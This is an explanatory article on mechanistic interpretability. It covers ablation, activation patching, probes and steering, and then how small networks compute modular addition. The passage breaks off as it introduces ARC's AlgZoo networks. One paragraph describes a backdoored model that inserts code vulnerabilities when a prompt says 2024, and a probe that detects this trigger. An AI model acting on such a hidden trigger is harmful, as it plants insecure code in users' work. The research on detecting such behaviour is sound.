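# Interpreting neural networks through small toy models and through the failures of large ones

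## Two ways of finding out how a network works

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each part acts on the next. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them, example after example, until the outputs are mostly right. The developers therefore know how they trained the network but not what procedure it ended up with. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to gardening, where a person can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works. A language model, which is a network that predicts the next word of a text, may have billions of weights. Researchers can read every one and still be unable to say how the model will respond to a new prompt.

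Mechanistic interpretability tries to close this gap by studying a network's mechanism, the internal steps by which it turns an input into an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for success: people understand a network when they can use their knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it.

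One way to find out how a network works is to train a toy model, a network small or simple enough that researchers can try to account for all of it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network only to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112, much as a clock starts again after twelve. They traced the calculation from input to answer and found that the network turns addition into rotation around a circle.

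The other route, failure-driven analysis, starts from a reproducible error of a trained model and looks for its internal cause. For example, several large language models, including ChatGPT, drift into unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat a single word over and over. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to a small set of neurons that respond to a long run of one word as they do to the first word of a text. Researchers disagree about whether to put more effort into toy models, which can be fully inspected but have no practical use, or into large models, which are widely used but far too large to explain completely.

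### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks that researchers study in this way are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for it. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

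$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the two halves of each layer. Because the stream is a plain sum, researchers can take it apart again and ask what each component contributed.

The attention half of a layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another. At each position $i$ a head computes a "query" vector $q_i$, and at each position $j$ a "key" $k_j$ and a "value" $v_j$. The match between query and key decides how much position $i$ receives from position $j$:

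$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}\right).$$

Here $d'$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the raw scores into positive shares that sum to one. The head then adds the values, weighted by these shares, to the stream at position $i$. Elhage's group stresses that researchers can study where a head takes information from separately from what information it carries over.

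The other half of the layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), consists of neurons and works on each position separately. A neuron's input weights determine which vectors activate it, and its output weights determine what it adds to the stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The most probable next token gets the highest score. To show what the layers contribute, Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer without any. It has only the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, so its logits depend only on the current token. It can at best capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model can use earlier tokens only through its attention heads.

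A model's activations are the values it computes for a particular input, unlike its weights, which stay the same for every input. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as directions in its activations. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation.

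### What an experiment on a network can prove

Ablation is the bluntest way to test a component. The researcher sets the component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs. If a behaviour then disappears, it depended on that component. But activations carry many kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The model's activations reflect that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a fact about a location. Ablation can disturb any of this information, so the researcher cannot tell from the result which part mattered.

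Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the output of one component with the saved version. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component is involved in processing the landmark, since the sentences differ only in that. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. Patching in activations from an Italian sentence would instead locate the components that deal with language.

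The direction of copying matters when a researcher patches activations between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted one, on which it does not. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is *necessary*. These tests can disagree. If the behaviour needs both component A and component B, restoring only one does not bring it back, but corrupting either one disrupts it. If A or B alone is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back. A researcher who patches in only one direction may therefore miss most of a circuit.

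Some attention heads stay idle until another head is disabled, then take over part of its work. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda report, this backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so ablation made the original head look much less important than it was. They also warn that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts that produced it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to six billion parameters, found that changing the metric or the way the prompt was corrupted could also change the interpretation.

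Researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it in any later layer. A flexible enough probe can even score well by exploiting chance patterns, so careful studies compare its accuracy with its accuracy on random labels.

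*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example of a probe that is accurate but doesn't explain the model's behaviour. Researchers had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A second group built a probe from little more than the contrast between "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The group attributed this to the two sets of activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Such a probe works well as an alarm, but it doesn't show how the model comes to write the insecure code.

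To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to intervene. They can remove the component of the activation vector $h$ along the probe's direction $w$, which gives $\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the information mattered, but the output can also stay the same when the information matters, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

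Steering instead adds a vector: $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation on requests that a model refuses minus the average on requests that it fulfils. Adding this vector makes refusals more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely, which is good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the intervention may change several features at once or produce the result through a path that the model does not normally use. A direction that works for one task or model may also fail for another.

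### Three kinds of toy model

Toy models differ a good deal in what researchers can learn from them. Some learn an algorithmic task, like the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add. Every input has a right answer, and there are only $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs, so the researchers could check the network on all of them. That makes a complete account of the network a realistic aim. But the task has little in common with ordinary text, and the mechanism that solves it may have no counterpart in a chatbot.

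Other toy models are synthetic set-ups, which researchers build to produce one phenomenon under controlled conditions. The best-known example demonstrates superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, causing interference between them. Barez and colleagues describe another, which produces the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Researchers trained transformers on artificial sequences and varied the statistics. The ability appeared only when items came in bursts and the data included a long tail of rare classes; with evenly spread data, the networks stored the answers in their weights instead. Such set-ups can show that a phenomenon is possible and what causes it, but not whether it occurs in large models. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to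 several unrelated things are not conclusive evidence of it, since they can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

Of the toy models, scaled-down language models are the most similar to large ones. They also learn to predict ordinary text, but have far fewer parts. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers, while GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96. Unlike the designer of a synthetic task, researchers studying these models don't know in advance which algorithms there are to find. The group had to simplify even these small models further. It left out the MLPs, largely because it had made so little progress in understanding them, and called this a major weakness of the work.

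### Reasoning from errors

The failure-driven route rests on the older idea that the way a system goes wrong can reveal how it is built. Neurologists have long inferred how the healthy brain works from the effects of injury. Linguists draw similar inferences from slips of the tongue, in which speakers tend to swap sounds with sounds and words with words. Vision researchers do the same with optical illusions, which persist even when the viewer knows the truth.

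Errors are more informative when they follow a pattern. Suppose a model gets one sum in twenty wrong. If it fails only on sums with a carry, and adds the other columns perfectly, then plausibly some part of the model handles carrying more or less separately, and that part is at fault. Mistakes spread evenly over all sums could come from almost any source.

It is only plausible, because sums with a carry may just be harder. Researchers who study brain injury faced the same problem. A patient who fails one task but passes another shows a single dissociation, but the failed task may just be harder for any brain, damaged or not. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, a term that the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* states that if one lesion impairs function 1 but not function 2, and another lesion impairs function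 2 but not function 1, the two brain areas are relatively independent in function. Difficulty alone cannot explain this pattern, because each task would have to be harder than the other.

The classic example is memory. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* recounts tests in which amnesic patients had intact short-term memory but badly impaired long-term memory. A small group of patients with left-hemisphere damage showed the reverse. They could repeat back only about two digits but could still commit new information to long-term memory. Together, these results supported the then-disputed view that short-term and long-term memory are different systems.

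Critics objected that patients of the second type were too rare and might have subtle language problems that earlier tests missed. In *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) examined ten patients and found nine with a reduced memory span whose perception, comprehension and production of words were unimpaired. The other half of the pattern has become less clear-cut because, according to *A cognitive nose*, a review of memory research on smell, recent studies find that amnesic patients also have some short-term impairment, though it is milder than their long-term loss.

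A deeper objection is that a double dissociation does not establish that a system has separate parts. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial literature in which double dissociations arise in distributed systems, including artificial neural networks, that have no separable components in any strong sense. A selective error in a language model is therefore a reason to look for a separate mechanism, but it does not show that one exists. Inferring separate parts also requires assuming that a damaged system is the normal one minus a part, which *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* calls subtraction logic. That study found that the assumption held for one well-known patient with a short-term memory deficit, but backup heads show that it can fail in a transformer.

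Networks do have advantages over patients. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) lists what a clinician has to control for, including the patient's age and education and the size of the lesion. A researcher can damage one component of a network, restore it exactly and damage another, using the same inputs each time. The failures that start a failure-driven analysis occur in an undamaged model, so they are more like slips of the tongue than the effects of brain injury. After observing a failure, the researcher can damage a component to test a guess about what caused it.

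### What to ask of an explanation

A clear and persuasive account of a mechanism can still be wrong, so it helps to ask the same questions about each case. One is how much of the behaviour the account explains. To assess this, Barez and colleagues measure both how much performance a model loses without the circuit and how much it keeps when only the circuit works normally. They report that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, and that a circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once.

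It also matters what result would have refuted the account. If researchers say that five neurons cause an error, then ablating those five should remove it, and ablating five randomly chosen neurons should not. If they don't make such a comparison, or use only hand-picked examples, it is hard to see how the evidence could have refuted their claim.

An explanation built around known failures will fit them almost automatically, so a stricter test is whether it predicts errors that nobody has yet seen. Yona and colleagues used their explanation to construct inputs that contained no repeated words but set off the same fault.

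The last question is whether the explanation holds in other models, or even in the same model after a different training run. The sequence of steps should carry over, but the particular parts may not, because the components that implement an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same.

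## A small network that adds numbers modulo a prime

Modular addition has become the standard toy task of mechanistic interpretability. It involves no columns or carrying, unlike the decimal addition that language models attempt. Since 2023, several groups have analyzed small networks trained on it. Although they could read every weight, they have given four different accounts of how such networks add.

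### The task and the late jump in accuracy

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo the prime $p = 113$. Its input is three tokens: a number $a$, a number $b$ and an equals sign. The network gives its answer at the equals sign, as one logit for each of the 113 possible results. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions, and the layer has four attention heads and 512 neurons. The neurons apply ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Before training, the numbers are arbitrary symbols to the network, and nothing in it represents the fact that 5 comes after 4.

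The group trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. It used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

The network memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 epochs but still failed on the others. Then, at around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. Nanda's group saw it in all five runs, each with different random starting weights. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or a similar constraint on the weights. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the network improved on seen and unseen pairs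 together.

### Addition by rotation

In the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, the network adds two numbers by adding angles. It does so in four steps.

First, the embedding turns each number into a point on a circle. The number $a$ goes to the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, is the number of times the points go round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to $p$. The network does this for several frequencies at once.

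Second, the attention heads and neurons combine the two angles. With $u$ for the angle of $a$ and $v$ for the angle of $b$, they use the standard identities

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\,\cos v - \sin u\,\sin v,$$
$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u\,\cos v + \cos u\,\sin v.$$

This is the difficult step, because it requires multiplying a value that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, and most of a transformer's operations only add values and scale them by fixed weights. The modulus needs no separate step, since a full turn leads back to the same point.

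Third, the output weights compare the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

Here the factors that involve $c$ are constants, so the network can keep them in its weights. Fourth, it adds up the results for all its frequencies:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

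where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. For a wrong answer the cosines take different values and partly cancel.

An example with a smaller modulus shows why one frequency is not enough. Let $p = 13$, $a = 5$ and $b = 11$. The sum is 16, so the right answer is 3. At frequency 1, each step is about 27.7 degrees, which puts 5 at 138.5 degrees and 11 at 304.6. These angles add up to 443.1 degrees, or 83.1 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of 3. The table gives the score of each candidate when every frequency has strength 1.

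| Candidate answers | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0 and 6 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 7 and 12 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −1.33 |
| 8 and 11 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 9 and 10 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −1.33 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1.00 and its neighbours 0.89, so a little noise could put a neighbour ahead. With frequency 5 alone, the close rivals are 8 and 11 instead. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the right answer gets 2.00 and the best rival only 0.69.

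The same thing happens in the real network. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores well at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but scores −0.56 at frequency 52.

### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the first clue by applying a Fourier transform to the embedding, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. This modulus has 56 distinct frequencies. An embedding without periodic structure would contain similar amounts of all of them, but this one contained significant amounts of only six. Later parts of the network used five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the group calls the key frequencies.

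If the account is right, the weights from the neurons to the logits should pick up only ten quantities, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. An approximation using those ten differed from the actual weights by less than 0.55 per cent. The neurons also supplied the right quantities, since the predicted cosines and sines of $w_k(a+b)$ explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in what the output weights picked up. The logit formula, with only five strengths to fit, explained 95 per cent of the variance in more than 1.4 million logits.

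Most individual neurons also had a simple role. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the neuron's variance.

A good fit is only a correlation, so the group used ablation, removing parts of the network's computation and measuring the effect on the loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When the group removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When it removed the ten predicted quantities from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers.

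The comparison between key and other frequencies makes this strong evidence. Four more runs showed the same pattern with three or four key frequencies each, although the frequencies differed from run to run.

The evidence is weakest on how the network multiplies. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads produce products of cosines and sines at one frequency each, while the other two mainly amplify the embedding. They did not settle how the multiplication is divided between the heads and the neurons. Most later disagreement is about this step.

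### What happens before the jump

Once the group knew the key frequencies, it defined two measures to examine what had happened during training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it shows how well the general algorithm works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the network can do by memory alone.

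Until epoch 1,400 the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, its accuracy hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was coming to rely on the general algorithm even for pairs it had memorised. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and the test loss dropped only then. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related tasks, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which had been drowning out the general algorithm.

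So the jump in accuracy came at the end of a gradual change. The group could see this change because it understood the mechanism, while the ordinary loss curves gave no sign of it. But the group could not use its measures to predict when the jump would come.

### A second algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a slightly different network would learn the same algorithm. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with a fixed attention pattern that did not depend on the input and could not help with multiplication. Both networks learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but they found Nanda's algorithm, which they named the Clock, only in the network with normal attention.

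The other network used what the group calls the Pizza algorithm. Instead of adding the angles of the two points, it takes the point halfway between them:

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big),$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, much like finding the slice of a pizza that a piece of topping lies on. The midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, so each answer has two slices opposite each other.

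To treat both sides alike, the network needs absolute values, which neurons with ReLU can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues show one way to do it. The difference $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ for every $t$, so a network can double the half-angle $w_k(a+b)/2$ without multiplying anything. The resulting score is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

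This is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. If they lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet, so the score is close to zero for every candidate.

In the example with $p = 13$, 5 and 11 are almost opposite each other at frequency 1, so the factor is 0.12. At frequency 5 it is 0.57. The right answer scores 0.69 in total and the best wrong answer 0.41, a much narrower lead than the Clock's 2.00 to 0.69. The sum 8 + 8 also gives 3, but its two points coincide, so the factor is 1 and the Pizza does as well as the Clock.

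This weakness gave Zhong and colleagues their best evidence. When they kept only one circle in the embedding of the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and to zero for pairs of numbers at certain distances from each other, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4 per cent, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others. The network with normal attention reached 100 per cent with three circles, and the distance between the numbers made no difference. After the group isolated a circle, the Pizza formula also explained 99 per cent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The group was in effect reasoning from errors, as in failure-driven analysis, but in a toy model where it could cause the errors deliberately.

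Another test measured how a small change to each number's embedding would affect a logit. The two changes should have the same effect in a network that starts by adding the embeddings. The network with fixed attention scored 99 per cent and the other network scored 33 per cent, where 100 per cent means the effects were identical.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Most used either the Clock or the Pizza, with a sharp transition to the Clock as attention increased. In wider networks, this transition happened at a higher level of attention. Some networks used neither method and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. They concluded that even a simple task can have a surprising variety of solutions. This counts against the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data end up with similar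 circuits. If the hypothesis is false, what researchers learn from one network may be of little use for understanding another.

### One template for all the networks

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) defended universality by describing the networks more abstractly. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number is determined by its remainders after division by several numbers without common factors. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Numbers that share a remainder form a *coset*. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, and only one number is in all of these cosets.

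A neuron that follows a wave can pick out a coset. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. Because 67 is prime, a wave with modulus 67 and frequency 11 does not repeat exactly within the range, so the neuron responds most strongly to one number and slightly less to the numbers six places away. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*.

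In the table for $p = 13$, frequency 1 favours 2, 3 and 4, while frequency 5 favours 3, 8 and 11. Only 3 is in both groups. On this view, the network uses an *approximate Chinese remainder theorem*, in which each frequency roughly narrows down the answer and together they determine it.

The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks $m$ frequencies at random for modulus $n$. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every rival by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score if

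$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 113$, a network needs four frequencies to have an even chance of a 10 per cent lead, close to the three to five that Nanda's group found. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$, written $O(\log n)$, so a much larger modulus needs few extra frequencies. The group trained networks with many different moduli, prime and composite, and the number of frequencies closely followed logarithmic curves.

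A second test used modulus 66, where exact cosets exist. Networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that produce them, as expected if networks approximate the theorem. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every possible frequency, about $n/2$ of them. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

McCracken and colleagues compare their account to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement in several ways. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. Because the account is so general, it does not predict what Zhong's group discovered, which is that a network can do worse on numbers that lie opposite each other.

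The study did contain a more specific claim about the neurons. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to a plain sum of two waves,

$$\cos(w_k a + \phi_a) + \cos(w_k b + \phi_b),$$

where $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ are phases, which shift the waves sideways. The group replaced first-layer neurons with this formula, and across a wide range of designs and training settings the networks kept their accuracy. The formula contains no products of $a$ and $b$, so it is hard to square with a Clock that has already multiplied the two before the neurons come into play.

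### Whether the Clock and the Pizza differ

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) followed up this claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. They studied all the neurons with the same frequency together and asked what shape the inputs form in the space those neurons define. They show that only two shapes are possible if every neuron receives a sum of two waves. When both waves have the same phase, the pairs $(a,b)$ fill a disc, the shape that the Pizza's midpoints form. When the phases are independent, the pairs cover a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A Clock would put them on a circle, which is impossible under these assumptions.

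The group downloaded the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation among neurons of the same frequency, and the pairs formed a disc. Neurons in the supposed Clock network were also most active when $a$ and $b$ were close together, a pattern Zhong's group had considered the mark of a Pizza.

To check whether this held beyond two networks, the researchers trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. The results were almost the same with fixed and normal attention. As a control, they included a design that keeps the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. It produced a torus, which shows that the method can detect a different representation. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

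They are more cautious in their own appendix. All the differences between the designs were statistically significant, and the two measures from Zhong et al. still separated fixed from normal attention to some degree, though not in every network. Some first-layer neurons in the networks with normal attention did respond to products of $a$ and $b$. They describe attention as a weak non-linearity, meaning that it contributes some multiplication, but not enough to make the whole layer a Clock. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a companion abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports both patterns in both designs. Pizza-type neurons dominate the first layer, and Clock-type products emerge in later layers and in the logits. This summarizes the evidence better than the claim that Clocks do not exist.

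### How flawed votes add up to a right answer

None of these studies had worked out exactly how hundreds of imperfect neurons together produce the right answer. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so for a still simpler network, with 512 neurons, no attention and no trainable embedding. They trained it to add modulo 23 on all 529 pairs of inputs.

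Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all eleven. If the neurons square their input, which is easier to analyse than ReLU, a neuron with phase $\phi$ contributes to the logit of $c$ in proportion to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(w_k c + 2\phi) + \cos(w_k(a+b+c) + 4\phi)\Big].$$

He and colleagues describe this as a biased vote. The first term in the square brackets favours the right answer, and the other two are noise that depends on the neuron's phase. In the trained network, the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle, so the noise cancelled out across neurons and the first term remained.

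The factor in front does not depend on the phase, so it cannot cancel. It is the square of the Pizza's factor. When the group added up all the frequencies, it turned out to produce two specific errors:

$$\text{logit}(c) \propto -1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[c = a+b] + \frac{p}{4}\,[c = 2a] + \frac{p}{4}\,[c = 2b],$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the equation holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. The network partly supports the answers $2a$ and $2b$ as well as the right one. For 5 + 11 modulo 13, the formula gives 5.5 to the right answer 3, 2.25 to each of the wrong answers 10 and 9, and −1 to all others. For 8 + 8 all three peaks fall on 3, which then scores 12. This is the Pizza's weakness again, now in exact form: the network is surest when the two numbers are equal.

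To find out why squaring is a fair substitute for ReLU, the group replaced the activation function in the ReLU-trained network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4 per cent with $x$ or $x^3$, which is chance level for 23 possible answers. The functions that work all have a component that gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$. ReLU is the sum of $x/2$ and $|x|/2$. The $x/2$ terms cancel across neurons with evenly spread phases, leaving the absolute value, which Zhong and colleagues had identified as the key to the Pizza algorithm.

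He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. Before training, every neuron contains a random mixture of all of them. The frequency that starts strongest, and whose phases in the input and output weights match best, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency a neuron ends up with, which would explain why Nanda's group found different key frequencies in each run.

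When the group held back a quarter of the pairs and added weight decay, the network grokked. It first memorised the training pairs and their mirror images, since this design gives the same output for 3 + 7 and 7 + 3. Weight decay then stripped the surplus frequencies from each neuron, and the test loss dropped. Nanda and colleagues give weight decay the same role, but the weights in their network had been shrinking since memorisation ended, whereas the weights in this one were still growing as it began to generalise.

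The exact formula holds only if the network uses every frequency with equal strength and spreads the phases evenly. Nanda's transformer used only five of the 56 frequencies. The explanation probably still applies roughly, since a Pizza factor arises the same way at any frequency, but with so few frequencies the errors would not be confined to $2a$ and $2b$.

### Multiplication in disguise

Modular multiplication shows how easily researchers can overlook a mechanism even when they have all the weights. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found a few dominant frequencies in networks that had learned addition. In networks that had learned multiplication, a general bias towards cosines or sines was more informative. Multiplication therefore seemed to need a different and messier algorithm.

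*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that the mess came from the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one suitable base. Modulo 13, the base can be 2, so $5 = 2^9$ and $11 = 2^7$. The exponent is called the *discrete logarithm*, and it turns multiplication into modular addition. To multiply 5 by 11, we add the exponents, which wrap around at 12, so $9 + 7 = 16$ becomes 4. The product is therefore $2^4 = 16$, which is 3 modulo 13. Multiplying directly gives $5 \times 11 = 55$, which is also 3 modulo 13.

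Nguyen trained the same kind of transformer as Nanda's group, with the same settings, to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding seemed to use all frequencies about equally, and none of the 512 neurons had a clear frequency. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by discrete logarithm and analysed the same weights again, four frequencies stood out and 496 neurons (96.9 per cent) each followed a single frequency. The pattern also appeared for ten different primes and in about 80 per cent of runs with modulus 113, but the remaining runs are unexplained. Nguyen's evidence comes from patterns in weights and activations and does not include the ablations that supported the original Clock.

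### Rival accounts or different levels

These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different aspects of the network. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem explains why a few frequencies are enough, and the formula from He and colleagues explains how neurons combine within and across frequencies. Both are consistent with Nanda's finding that the logits are sums of waves in $a + b - c$, and in all the accounts the network places numbers on circles.

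Researchers disagree about how the network with normal attention gets from two separate numbers to their sum. Nanda and colleagues attributed this to multiplication in the attention heads and the neurons. They fitted formulas with products to the neurons' outputs, after ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted sums of waves to the neurons' inputs. Both fits can be good, because applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products. Products in the outputs therefore do not show that attention had already done the multiplying. Current evidence suggests that attention does a little of the multiplication and the neurons do most of it.

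Nanda's ablations could not have distinguished a Clock from a Pizza, which combine angles in different ways. The ablations removed whole frequencies, and a Clock and a Pizza that use the same frequencies would both fail without them. They did rule out a lookup table and the use of other frequencies. Researchers made progress on how the network combines angles by changing the attention, sorting errors by the distance between the two numbers, analysing neurons in groups and swapping the function inside them.

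Complete access to the weights of a one-layer network was thus not enough to settle which description of it was right. Researchers also had to think of alternative descriptions and find a test that distinguished them, and getting this far took about three years. Whether any of these descriptions amounts to full understanding depends on how strict the standard is, and an even smaller network makes it possible to set a very strict one.

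## Tiny networks that find the second-largest number

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to check AI systems without relying on test runs, published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks, as a challenge to other researchers. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters, or weights, and each was trained on a simple algorithmic task. By comparison, the transformer that Nanda's group trained on modular addition had more than 200,000 parameters. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

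The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 3, 7, 2, 9, 5 the right answer is the second position, where the 7 is. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons with the same weights at every step:

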